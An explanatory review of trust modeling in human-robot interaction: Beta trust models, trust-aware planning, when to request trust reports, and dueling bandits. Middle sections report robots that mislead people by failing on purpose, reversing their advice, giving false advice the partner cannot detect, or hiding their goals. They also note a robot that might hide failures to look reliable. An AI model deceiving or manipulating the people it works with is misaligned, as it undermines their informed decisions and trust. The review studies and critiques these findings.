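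Later experiments found the same three types. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, 45 people searched 100 houses with advice from a drone. The model's error was 0.127, well above the original figure, even though it received more reports (the first 20 and then one in every five). The task was also harder to score. The drone's advice counted as a success if following it would have brought a higher immediate reward than doing the opposite.

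Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, tested 130 people with a less reliable threat detector, which was right 62 to 70 percent of the time. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow its alerts without checking. Chung and Yang also predicted each person's type from traits such as extraversion and neuroticism, with 70 percent accuracy. Guessing "Bayesian decision maker" for everyone would have been equally accurate, since 91 of the 130 people were of that type. The prediction could still be useful if it identifies some people of the other types before they start work.

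Negativity bias is also less universal than the example weights suggest. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) modeled how people supervising a simulated search team responded to good and bad performance, fitting each response separately. They classed 59 percent of the people as ambivalent, 33 percent as pessimistic and 8 percent as optimistic. The Beta model can represent all three groups because w_f does not have to be larger than w_s.

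### Limits, and a version with continuous rewards

Guo and Yang assume that the robot's ability stays constant. This is a serious limit for a system that learns, because large counts from earlier tasks make predicted trust slow to change. If the robot in the example became perfect after its first 100 tasks, it would need 125 successes in a row to raise predicted trust from 0.62 to 0.8. The model also needs a yes-or-no result immediately after each task. The test covered only 100 tasks in about an hour.

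In the model, only successes and failures change trust, but in practice an apology can change it too. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's failure lowered average trust from 76.5 to 57.0. The robot then made a sad face and apologized, which restored 44 percent of the loss. In a second task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1, and the apology restored 38 percent. The second drop was slightly larger than the first, although we would expect a smaller one if trust were stabilizing. However, the tasks were different, and two failures are too few to show whether trust stabilizes.

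*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no result with a continuous reward. In the experiment, a robot arm carried a tile past an obstacle in 20 steps. A person first demonstrated the task by moving the arm, and a neural network learned from the demonstrations to give each step a reward r between −1 and 1. If r is above a fitted threshold, the step adds w_s × r to a. Otherwise, it adds w_f × e^|r| to b. The method also discounts old evidence.

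The formula itself builds in much of the negativity bias. The fitted weights were similar, at 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure, but the formula multiplies the success weight by r, which is at most 1, and the failure weight by e^|r|, which is at least 1. A good step therefore adds no more than 3.79, while a bad step adds between 4.54 and 12.3.

In five test runs, Dagdanov and colleagues compared the estimated trust at the end of each run with the person's own report. The new method's average error was 4.6 percentage points, against 12.3 for their implementation of the Guo-Yang model. The older model was closer in the first two runs, where the robot succeeded, and much further off in the last three. This is weak evidence because all the data came from one participant, a 25-year-old with experience of working with robots. He also reported his trust only after each run, so the data can't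 confirm the new method's estimate that his trust fell below 10 percent halfway through the first run and then recovered to 21 percent.

### Planning with trust as part of the state

A robot can use such a model to plan by adding the person's trust to the state of an MDP, so that an action can earn reward now and also affect what the person will do later. With the Beta model, the added state is the pair (a, b).

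Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built a planner of this kind, the trust-POMDP, in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018). A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent can't see part of the state, in this case the person's trust. Their trust model uses a seven-point scale and normal distributions instead of a Beta distribution, but the planning problem is the same.

In their experiment, a robot and a person clear three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. When the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and take the object. The team's rewards are as follows.

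| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people to model how trust changed and how it affected the decision to step in, then tested the model with a robot that never failed. A planner that ignored trust started with the glass, the most valuable object, and people often stopped it. The trust-POMDP moved the bottles first, which built up trust, and left the glass until last. Among 201 people online, this cut interventions on the glass by 31 percent and on the can by 54 percent. With a real robot and 20 people, it cut interventions on the glass by 71 percent, and nobody stopped the robot from taking the can. The people and robot together earned significantly more reward in both tests.

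Here exploration means acting to reveal or change the person's trust so that later actions bring more reward. Guo and Yang only mention this kind of use.

The planner behaves differently if the robot is bad at part of the job. Suppose the robot drops the glass 90 percent of the time. Letting it try then has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, compared with 0 if the person steps in, so high trust is harmful. Chen and colleagues allowed the robot to fail on purpose and reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3. In simulation, the robot reached for the can first, to test the person's trust. If the person stepped in, trust was already low enough. Otherwise, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person more likely to take the glass.

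Failing with a bottle lowers the reward by 0.3, so this trick is worthwhile if it makes the person even about 4 percentage points more likely to take the glass. Across 10,000 simulated runs, with no human participants, the robot that maximized reward averaged a reward of −1.36, while one that maximized trust averaged −1.65.

### When misleading people pays

Chen's robot fails on purpose to prevent a broken glass, but other planners mislead people for reasons unrelated to protecting them.

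*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) uses the Beta model in a planner for a simulated search of 15 sites. The robot advises a person whether to put on slow, heavy protective gear before entering each site. The person follows the advice with probability a/(a+b). The robot's best choice depends on how the planner models a person who doesn't follow the advice.

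If a person who distrusts the robot does the opposite of what it recommends, low trust is as useful to the robot as high trust. At a trust level of 0.2, a robot whose goal is for the person to leave the gear off can recommend wearing it and achieve that goal 80 percent of the time. The worst level is 0.5, where the robot has no influence. From there, trust falls faster than it rises because w_f is larger than w_s (20 against 10 in the simulation). At Beta(100, 100), a failure raises the robot's chance of achieving its goal next time to 54.5 percent, while a success raises it to 52.4 percent.

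If the person instead ignores the robot and decides alone, the robot doesn't mislead them, because it has better information and does best when they listen.

To discourage manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for gaining trust, and this bonus shrinks as the mission goes on. The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions in which the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends when they distrust it. Rewards are negative because they count injuries and lost time.

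| Starting trust | Robot maximizes | Mission reward | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Mission reward | −798 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | Mission reward plus trust bonus | −801 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | Mission reward | −768 | 0.22 |
| 0.33 | Mission reward plus trust bonus | −833 | 0.35 |

The bonus barely lowers the robot's score with a trusting person, but lowers it by 65 points with a distrustful one, because the robot gives up a manipulation that was working. Manipulation does harm, however, if the robot is wrong about the person. When a distrustful person ignored the advice, a robot that expected them to do the opposite scored −809, against −711 for one that expected to be ignored. Psychologists have observed people doing the opposite of what other people tell them, but the simulation can't show how often people do this with robots.

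A bonus for trust may also teach the robot to hide its deception. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulated a card game in which an opponent may lie about the cards they put down. The robot secretly knows whether the opponent is lying and advises its human partner whether to challenge. A challenge reveals the cards. Without one, the partner never learns whether the advice was good, so the Beta model leaves trust unchanged.

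Yu and colleagues trained the robot on 8,000 simulated games with different rewards. The table shows how often a distrustful partner made the right decision, and how many times the robot got the intended decision by giving such a partner false advice.

| Robot's reward | Right decisions | False advice, cards turned over | False advice, cards left face down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team result | 73% | 3,484 | 454 |
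| Team result plus trust | 54% | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Team result, plus trust only when trust is low | 42% | 192 | 1,468 |

Yu and colleagues see the last version as a good balance between trust and performance. But random advice led to the right decision 53 percent of the time, so a distrustful partner did worse with this robot than with one that guessed. The trust bonus reduced false advice overall but more than tripled the false advice that the partner could not discover. The bonus rewards the robot for being trusted, not for being honest, so it discourages only false advice that the partner could discover.

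Such behavior does mislead people. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) studied robots whose goals differ from those of the person they work with. They define trust as the person's assumption that the robot acts only to do its job, not to influence the person. In one example, a robot that could easily carry four plates brings only one, so the person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two more. The robot's reward is 0.4 higher than if it had carried all four itself, and the person's is 2 lower.

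Losey and Sadigh also had ten people balance a simulated pole with a robot's help. The robot was rewarded for keeping the pole upright but also for getting the person to do more of the work, so it sometimes tipped the pole on purpose. People worked harder, but the pole stayed upright for less of the time. They also wrongly concluded that the robot was not trying to keep it upright. Their average agreement that it was trying to do so fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Losey and Sadigh suggest that such behavior could help in rehabilitation, where a patient benefits from doing more of the exercise. That is a reasonable use, but the patient could agree to it in advance.

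### Limiting the cost of building trust

If a designer does want the robot to build trust, how large should the bonus be? A small one may change nothing, and a large one may make the robot neglect its task. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, proved a theorem that lets the designer set a limit on the loss in advance. Reward shaping means adding an extra reward to guide what an agent does. Their extra reward has the form

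bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ gives each state a score and each later reward counts for γ times the one before. Over N tasks, the score of every intermediate state enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so those scores cancel. The bonuses add up to γᴺ × Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state), and every policy has the same starting state. If the robot gives up task reward to earn bonuses, it must therefore reach a final state with a higher score, and

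task reward given up ≤ γᴺ × (expected final Φ with the bonus − expected final Φ without it)

A designer who limits how much the final scores can differ also limits the loss. In the Beta model, a rises by w_s after each success, so after N tasks it has grown by somewhere between 0 and N × w_s. To keep the loss below a chosen amount ε, the designer can set

Φ = ε × a / (γᴺ × N × w_s)

Without discounting, this is a bonus of ε/N for each success. With 15 tasks and ε = 30, every success earns an extra 2. The bonuses can't total more than 30, so the robot will never give up more than 30 to earn them.

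Guo and colleagues tried this in a version of the search task, again with a simulated person who tends to do the opposite of the robot's advice when trust is low. With no bonus, the robot reversed its advice once trust fell below about half. It gave honest advice in more states with ε = 30, and in most states with ε = 300. The loss stayed within ε.

The theorem limits what the robot gives up, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will gain a certain amount of trust or stop misleading people. The bonus encourages honesty in the search task because every site reveals whether the advice was right, so the robot can raise trust only by being right. In the card game, where wrong advice can go unnoticed, the same bonus would protect people less.

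### Raising trust or matching it to reliability

A person can trust a robot too much, as the wine glass example shows. Chen and colleagues argue that a robot should match a person's trust to what it can do. With the reward-shaping method, the designer can choose a target level of trust and reward the robot for moving the person's trust up or down towards it.

Matching is the better aim, but the target is hard to set. A trust rating is not a probability, so a success rate of 80 percent does not necessarily call for a rating of 0.8, and two people who give that rating may rely on the robot to different degrees. For the person in the first example, trust settles at 0.62 however long the robot works at 80 percent. If the robot treated the gap between 0.62 and 0.8 as an error, it would have to raise its measured success rate to 91 percent to close it, and the easiest way might be to choose easy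 tasks or hide its failures.

The right amount of reliance also depends on what is at stake. With the rewards in the table-clearing task, the person should let the robot try the glass if its chance of success is above 75 percent, and the can if it is above 67 percent. For a bottle, any chance of success is enough. If the robot succeeds 70 percent of the time with every object, the person should let it take the bottles and the can but not the glass, which a single level of trust can't express. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that trust in a machine's different functions may need several numbers.

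A better target is therefore whether the person relies on the machine when it is likely to help and steps in when it isn't. But choosing this target leaves open which methods the machine may use. Chen's robot leads the person to the right decision about the glass by giving a false impression of how well it handles bottles. It fails on purpose partly because it can't speak. An assistant that can write to its customers could instead tell them which kinds of request it often gets wrong.

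## When to ask for a trust report

A machine that plans around a person's trust has to estimate that trust. Asking the person for a trust report can improve the estimate, but it also interrupts their work. The simplest policy is to ask at regular intervals. Guo and Yang measured how the accuracy of their Beta model depends on the trust report gap, the number of tasks between consecutive reports.

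### Reports at fixed intervals

The 39 people in the drone experiment rated their trust after each of 100 tasks. Guo and Yang trained the model on each person's first ten ratings, then gave it one rating in every 2, 5, 10 or 25. The table shows the model's root-mean-square error on the other 90 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Trust report gap | Reports after training (about) | Average error | Standard deviation across people |
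|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tasks | 45 | 0.059 | 0.050 |
| 5 tasks | 18 | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| 10 tasks | 9 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| 25 tasks | 3 | 0.085 | 0.062 |

The first few reports help most. Each extra report cut the error by about 0.002 between 3 and 9 reports, but by only about 0.0002 between 18 and 45. Guo and Yang conclude that a gap of 25 greatly reduces accuracy. On a 100-point slider, though, the difference in error between 3 reports and 45 is 2.6 points, and whether that is worth 42 more interruptions depends on how the system uses its estimate.

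The error also varied more between people than between schedules. A gap between reports that suits the average person will therefore be too short for someone whose trust the model already predicts well.

Guo and Yang also varied the number of training ratings while keeping the gap at 10. The average error was 0.076 with 5 ratings, 0.072 with 10, 0.071 with 20 and 0.068 with 40, so training beyond 10 ratings helped little. Five ratings were too few for some people, and the standard deviation across people rose to 0.079.

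Two of these results used about 28 reports each. Twenty training ratings followed by one rating every ten tasks gave an error of 0.071, while ten training ratings followed by one every five tasks gave 0.064. The longer training did worse even though Guo and Yang scored it only on the last 80 tasks, when most people's trust had settled. Reports spread through the work seem more useful than the same number at the start.

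However, everyone in the experiment gave all 100 ratings, and Guo and Yang created the gaps by withholding ratings from the model. People who gave only three reports after training might have been less tired or thought less about their trust. The figures measure how much worse the model does with fewer ratings, but not how people respond to being asked less often.

### Why a wide Beta is the wrong signal

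In the Guo-Yang model, a+b grows with every task, so the Beta distribution for a person's trust narrows whether or not the person gives a report. Asking for a report whenever the distribution is wide therefore fails in this model.

For the person in the earlier example, who starts at Beta(100, 50), 80 successes and 20 failures reduce the standard deviation from 0.038 to 0.009. If successes and failures come at a steady rate, a system that asks whenever the standard deviation is above 0.02 will stop asking after about 17 tasks, even if the person has not answered any questions.

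The model describes each person with four numbers, which are the starting values of a and b and the weights for success and failure. The width of the Beta distribution shows how far ratings would scatter around the prediction if those numbers were exactly right. Asking for a report doesn't reduce that scatter, but it improves later predictions by correcting the four numbers. Because the model treats the best-fitting numbers as known, the distribution leaves out the uncertainty that a report can reduce.

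### Separating scatter from doubt about the person

To include that uncertainty, we can consider every set of personal numbers that is still plausible. Let m = a/(a+b) be the trust that one such set predicts. The total variance of the person's trust then has two parts:

variance of trust = average of m(1 − m)/(a+b+1) + variance of m

where the average and the variance on the right are taken over the plausible sets. The first part is the scatter, and the second is doubt about the person.

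Suppose a person's trust starts at Beta(100, 50) and each success adds 20 to a. The system is given both facts, but not whether a failure adds 50 or 20 to b, and it assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. The robot succeeds 80 percent of the time.

| Tasks so far | Predicted trust if a failure adds 50 | Predicted trust if a failure adds 20 | Standard deviation from scatter | Standard deviation from doubt |
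|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.024 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.086 |

The Beta distribution is widest before the first task, when a report can't reveal how the person reacts to failure because the robot hasn't failed yet. After 100 tasks the distribution is very narrow, but the two possible weights give clearly different predictions, so a single report would almost settle which weight is right. In this case, a system that asked only when the distribution was wide would ask for the least useful report and miss the most useful one.

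We can also work out how much one report helps. On average, it removes at least this share of the variance from doubt:

(variance from doubt) / (variance from doubt + variance from scatter)

The share is zero before the first task, 84 percent after ten tasks and 99 percent after 100. These figures are optimistic, because real ratings probably vary more than these narrow distributions imply. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07, close to the model's average error in the drone experiment, a report after 100 tasks would remove at least 60 percent. The share would be even smaller for the "oscillators", whose ratings swing widely. A large prediction error is therefore not enough reason to keep asking someone for reports.

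The published model doesn't calculate the variance from doubt, but a system could estimate it from the parameters fitted to earlier users. It would weight each earlier user's parameter set by how well it fits the new user's reports, then measure how much the sets' predictions differ. A report is informative when the differences are large compared with the scatter.

### Whether the answer would change a decision

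An informative report may still not be worth asking for. In an invented example, an assistant receives a reward of 1 whenever a customer follows its recommendation. Customers follow a plain recommendation with probability equal to their trust. A recommendation with an explanation yields an average reward of 0.6, after a deduction for preparing the explanation, whatever the customer's trust. The assistant should leave out the explanation if trust is above 0.6.

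In each row of the table, the customer's trust has one of two values with equal probability, and a report would reveal which.

| Possible trust | Standard deviation from doubt | Expected reward without a report | Expected reward with a perfect report | Gain per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 or 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1.0 or 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
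| 0.65 or 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.025 |

When trust could be 0.8 or 0.4, a report lets the assistant give a plain recommendation if trust is 0.8 and an explanation if it is 0.4. When trust could be 0.9 or 0.7, a plain recommendation is best either way, so the assistant gains nothing by asking. The same is true for 1.0 or 0.6, although the doubt is as large as in the first row. In the last row the doubt is only a quarter as large, but an answer has some value because the two possible trust levels are on either side of 0.6.

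The total value of a trust report, like that of any query, is the gain per decision times the number of decisions it will improve. If asking a question lowers reward by 0.5, the assistant should ask the customer in the first row only if the answer will stay accurate for more than five decisions. A report that reveals how strongly someone reacts to failures can stay useful for as long as they use the system, but one that reflects a passing mood may be out of date by the next request.

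The choice between plain and explained recommendations resembles a problem in *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, a robot works for a supervisor who may stop it if it does something unexpected. While trust is low, the robot either follows plans that the supervisor expects or explains its plans, and both options take extra resources. Once trust is high, it can follow plans that take fewer resources but may look strange. The paper assumes that the robot can find out how much the supervisor trusts it, for example by asking questions. It doesn't account for the effort those questions take, so it doesn't address when they are worthwhile.

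The constructed example also assumes that a trust rating equals the chance that the person will follow advice. Evidence against this comes from Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*. People supervised a simulated robot arm that collected objects from grocery shelves, and rated from 0 to 10 how far they trusted it and how far they relied on it. The median reliance ratings were close to a straight line:

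reliance = 0.63 × trust + 3.27

If we treat reliance ratings as chances of following advice, a customer who rates their trust at 8 follows it 83 percent of the time, and one who rates it at 4 follows it 58 percent of the time. The gain from a perfect report then falls from 0.1 per decision to about 0.01, because a plain recommendation is nearly as good as an explained one even for the less trusting customer. A system therefore needs to learn how people's ratings relate to their behavior before it can estimate how useful a rating is.

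Together, these points give a rule for deciding when to ask:

1. Keep several plausible sets of personal numbers, weighted by how well they fit the person's reports so far.
2. Work out the best action under each set, using what is known about how trust affects behavior.
3. If the best action is the same under all of them, don't ask.
4. Otherwise, estimate the gain per decision from a report and multiply it by the number of decisions that the answer will improve.
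5. Ask if the result is greater than the cost of the interruption.

If a person's ratings are noisy, the system may need to consider several reports together in step 4, because one report might never change the choice even though three would.

### Learning about trust from behavior

The assistant also learns about trust by seeing whether a customer follows its advice, which takes none of the customer's time. In the first row of the example, the assistant can begin with a plain recommendation without losing anything, since both kinds of recommendation earn 0.6 on average. If the customer follows it, their expected trust rises to 0.67. If they don't, it falls to 0.5, and the assistant should explain its next recommendation. This observation adds an average of 0.04 per later decision, so a perfect report would then add only 0.06 instead of 0.1.

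Behavior reveals little, however, when the person would have done the same thing without advice. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, assume that a person with trust t follows a recommendation with probability t and otherwise decides alone. If q is the chance that the person would choose the recommended action anyway, then

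P(person does what the robot recommends) = t + (1 − t)q

For an obvious recommendation with q = 0.9, the probability is 0.94 at a trust level of 0.4 and 0.98 at 0.8. For a surprising one with q = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.46 and 0.82. Only the surprising recommendation clearly distinguishes the two trust levels.

Mangalindan and colleagues found a similar pattern with their robot arm. People supervising the robot could let it collect an object or interrupt and collect it themselves with a joystick. The robot succeeded 97 percent of the time in easy trials and 75 percent in hard ones, where obstacles blocked the direct path. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a model in which trust is either high or low and can't be seen directly. In easy trials, people let the robot continue with probability 1 when trust was high and 0.97 when it was low. In hard trials, those probabilities were 0.94 and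 0.43.

In the model, the chance of high trust starts at 82 percent. By Bayes' rule, it would fall to 32 percent if the supervisor interrupted the robot once in a hard trial, or rise to 91 percent if the supervisor let the robot continue. If the supervisor doesn't interrupt an easy trial, the chance barely changes.

Mangalindan and colleagues fitted this model to behavior alone, then compared its estimates with the trust ratings people gave each time the robot cleared a shelf. The median estimated chance of high trust rose with the rating but soon levelled off. The fitted curve gives 0.46 at a rating of 3, 0.81 at 5 and 0.88 at 10. The model could therefore identify low trust but hardly distinguished moderate from complete trust. Nobody gave a rating below 3, so the bottom of the scale is untested.

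*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reports a similar relationship in a delivery task, after averaging both the ratings and the estimates over three trials. Averaging removes some of the noise in people's answers but also hides quick changes in trust.

People also act for reasons other than trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from trusting behavior, which also depends on how much risk a person sees. For example, a customer might check a reply from an assistant they trust because a mistake would have serious consequences. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), supervisors of a similar robot also had to track a target. The paper's model suggests that interruptions in hard trials depend on people's engagement as well as their trust. A system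 that attributes every interruption to low trust could respond to the wrong problem.

Learning from behavior can also damage trust if the system has to give bad advice to get the evidence. *Minimax-optimal trust-aware multi-armed bandits* (Cai and Zhang, 2024) studies a bandit problem in which the system only recommends options. The person's trust is the probability that they follow a recommendation, a/(a+b), where a and b both start at 1. Each recommendation adds 1 to a if the person approves of the option, and 1 to b if not. Suppose the person approves of two options out of ten. After the system has recommended each option ten times, the person's trust has fallen from 0.5 to 0.21.

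An ordinary upper-bound rule explores much like this. Cai and Zhang prove that its regret can grow almost in proportion to the horizon, because the person soon stops listening and the system can no longer get them to use the best option. Their algorithm first recommends all the options equally often and records how often the person follows each recommendation. It then drops the options that reduce trust before exploring further. Its regret grows as the square root of the horizon, up to a logarithmic factor, if the person approves of at least one of the best options.

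The algorithm needs no trust reports, but its first stage still recommends options that lower trust. Asking the person which options they would consider could prevent some of that loss of trust.

### Asking for help is a different kind of query

Mangalindan and colleagues also studied when a robot should ask its supervisor for help. Asking for help can earn reward directly because the person takes over the task, whereas a trust report only provides information.

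The team earned 3 points if the robot collected an object by itself, 1 if it asked for help and 0 if the supervisor interrupted, and lost 4 if the robot failed. In the first experiment, the robot asked for help at random, in 10 percent of easy trials and 33 percent of hard ones. Mangalindan and colleagues recruited 39 students for 71 trials each, excluded six for inattention or failure to follow instructions, and fitted the trust model to data from the other 33.

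They then calculated the best policy for the fitted model. The robot should never ask for help in an easy trial. In a hard trial, it should ask if the estimated chance of high trust is 0.73 or less.

The immediate rewards explain this threshold almost completely. If the supervisor doesn't interrupt, trying a hard trial earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average. With interruptions included, the average reward for trying is about 1.18 when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, compared with 1 for asking. Trying and asking are equally good when the chance of high trust is about 0.73. The system therefore seems to ask for help mainly to avoid an interruption in the current trial, not to build trust for later ones.

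The second experiment compared a robot using this policy with one that ignored trust. Twenty new people took part, and the analysis used data from 18. Each person worked with both robots in random order, doing 20 easy and 20 hard trials with each. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). People also reported higher trust in a questionnaire after working with the trust-aware robot (an average of 50.7 against 44.9).

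The robot that ignored trust never asked for help, because it expected 1.02 points from trying a hard trial and 1 from asking. A robot that asked for help in every hard trial would have had almost the same expected score, but the experiment didn't include one. The result therefore can't separate the benefit of tracking trust from the benefit of asking for help at all.

It is also unclear whether a request for help repairs trust. In the fitted model, a request in a hard trial changes low trust to high with probability 0.13, but the stated uncertainty is 0.17. A success in a hard trial does so with probability 0.64, with a stated uncertainty of 0.27.

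The estimate of 0.13 matters because supervisors always took over when the robot asked, whatever their trust, so a request for help provided no evidence about trust. Suppose the estimated chance of high trust is 82 percent and the robot then fails a hard trial. The model lowers this chance to 57 percent. If the easy trials go well, the robot will ask for help in the next four hard trials, and the estimated chance will climb above 73 percent only because the model assumes that each request repairs some trust. If requests have no effect, the robot will start trying again while trust is still low.

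A trust report could be useful here. By the same figures, knowing for certain whether trust was high would be worth about 0.10 points in the next hard trial. The robot in the experiment couldn't use such reports, because Mangalindan and colleagues used the trust ratings only to check the model and compare the policies.

### Letting people report when they choose

A system can also let people choose when to report their trust, as with the voluntary slider in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*. The 65 participants directed a simulated robot arm on a space station and moved the slider during only 556 of the 2,061 grasps they watched.

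The timing of people's ratings depended mostly on the task, and little on the level of trust or whether the grasp succeeded. During the first three grasps of a trial, people were about seven times as likely to give a rating at any moment once the robot had placed an object as they were before. During the last grasp, they were about ten times as likely. In the first three grasps, ratings dropped off after about ten seconds, when the next grasp began.

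When people choose when to report their trust, silence is hard to interpret. A person who doesn't move the slider may trust the system as much as before, or may be busy watching the next grasp. A model that treats silence as "no change" would miss changes in trust during busy periods. Guo and Yang designed their model for people who report at their own discretion but tested it only with evenly spaced reports, so its accuracy with voluntary reports could be quite different.

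Williams and colleagues combined voluntary reports with a time limit. In their study, 51 people supervised a simulated search for survivors and could report at any time that their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. If someone went 45 seconds without a report, the simulation paused. This guaranteed a minimum number of reports while leaving most of the timing to the person. But the limit was the same for everyone, regardless of how uncertain the model was.

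Williams and colleagues fitted separate models to individuals and to groups of people who responded to performance in similar ways. The largest prediction errors were smaller for the pessimistic and optimistic group models than for the individual ones. The researchers think the individual models fitted the details of one session too closely and then did worse on the next. If so, a system might need only enough trust reports from each person to place them in a group.

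The comparison probably overstates the benefit of grouping people, though. The optimistic group was small, and the largest error among a few people will usually be smaller than the largest among everyone. The system still needs some reports to choose the group.

### How asking affects the person

Trust reports take time to answer, and *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (2024) warns that frequent or long surveys can also tire people and that earlier answers can influence later ones. This influence, called anchoring, would make a person's reports look more consistent than their trust is. A model that treats each report as independent evidence would then assign too much certainty to its estimates of the person's four numbers. A slider that stays where the person left it, like the one in the space station experiment, could make anchoring worse. Resetting it would probably produce more ratings,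 but it would also draw attention away from the task.

Long questionnaires are also poorly suited to frequent reports because even accurate answers may not show how much a person trusts the robot now. For example, a 12-item scale in *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) covers the whole interaction, with items such as the percentage of the time that the robot was dependable or followed directions. People can report their current trust with a single slider, although it can't show why their trust has changed.

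Interruptions can be more disruptive in real use than in experiments. Bhat and colleagues had 12 people rate their trust after each of 120 search sites, and paused the mission timer for each rating, which gave people time to think about their answers. A real search team can't pause time, so a system that asked as often could delay the search.

Asking might also change the person's trust. A question right after a failure could make the person think about the failure for longer, or it could make the machine seem attentive. People may also choose a rating to influence the machine. One participant in the space station experiment moved the slider to test whether it changed what the robot did. If a system explained more after every low rating, a customer who liked explanations would have a reason to report low trust.

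The nearest evidence is from *In Automation We Trust* (2020), in which an image classifier asked people to label some images. Average trust in the classifier was 5.89 when it always asked about images it was confident about, 5.68 when it chose at random and 5.23 when it always asked about images it was unsure of. Questions that expose a system's uncertainty may therefore lower trust, even though they are often the most informative. These results don't show that asking for a trust rating would have the same effect, because the classifier asked for labels, and the choice of images to label can also affect what a classifier learns.

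No published experiment appears to have used a system's own uncertainty to decide when to ask people for trust ratings, or to have directly tested whether giving such ratings changes trust. One experiment could address both questions by randomly assigning people to give no ratings, to give them at fixed intervals, or to give them at times set by an adaptive rule. Researchers could compare the total reward in each group after subtracting the time spent on ratings. They could also compare how often people followed the same surprising recommendations, which would provide evidence about trust even in the group without ratings.

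## Which preferences to ask about, and when to stop

The assistant needs preference reports to learn which of two replies a customer would rather have. It can choose which pairs of replies to show, and some pairs teach it much more than others.

### Dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit, the system picks two options in each round and a person says which one they prefer. Thompson sampling never asks for feedback when asking is optional and reduces the reward. But here every action is a comparison, so the rule for choosing actions also determines which questions the person is asked.

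*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the field and gives the usual measure of regret. This measure counts both options, since the customer has to read both. An option's loss is the chance that the customer would prefer the best option to it, minus 0.5, and the regret of a round is the average of the two losses. Suppose customers prefer A to B 70 percent of the time. Showing A and B has a regret of 0.1, and showing B twice has a regret of 0.2. Showing A twice has no regret, but the system learns nothing from it.

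"Best" needs a definition too, because customers might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One option beats another if people choose it over the other more than half the time. An option that beats all the others is a Condorcet winner, but there may be none if preferences form a cycle like this one. There is always at least one Copeland winner, which is an option that beats the most others, though several may tie.

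### Double Thompson Sampling

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, keep one Beta belief for each pair of options. If A has beaten B w times and lost l times, the belief about the chance that a person prefers A to B is Beta(w+1, l+1). Each round has two parts, which pick a lead option and then a challenger:

1. The method puts a confidence interval around each option's share of wins against each rival. It counts how many rivals each option could still beat if the upper ends of its intervals were right, and keeps only the options with the highest count.
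2. It draws one value from each pair's belief. The lead is the remaining option that beats the most others in these draws.
3. It makes fresh draws for the chance that each other option beats the lead, leaving out any option whose whole interval against the lead is above 0.5. The option with the highest draw becomes the challenger if that draw is above 0.5. Otherwise, the method compares the lead with itself.
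4. The person answers, and the method adds 1 to the matching count.

The fresh draws in step 3 are essential. Suppose there are only two options and the draw in step 2 favors A. If the method reused that draw, B would look worse than A, so the method would compare A with itself. Likewise, if the draw favored B, it would compare B with itself. The method would never compare A with B and would learn nothing.

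Step 1 prevents an option from staying in the lead just by winning many easy comparisons. With ten options, for example, A might beat each of the others 50.1 percent of the time, which makes it the Condorcet winner, while B loses narrowly to A but beats the other eight every time. In the draws, A wins each comparison only about half the time, averaging 4.5 wins, while B wins at least eight. Without step 1, B would lead in almost every round. Once the evidence shows that B loses to A, step 1 removes B, because B can beat at most eight rivals and A could still beat nine.

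With the settings in Wu and Liu's experiments, that would take about eight million comparisons between A and B. They offer a case like this only as an extreme illustration, and accept that the option with the highest average chance of winning (the Borda winner) may be a better choice here. That option is B, and a company would have little reason to ask millions of questions to replace it with A. Wu and Liu also found that step 1 rarely removed anything in practice.

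The exclusion in step 3 matters most when no option beats all the others. A Copeland winner may then lose to some option, and that option would have the highest draw against it in nearly every round. Without the exclusion, the method would keep comparing the two long after the result was clear.

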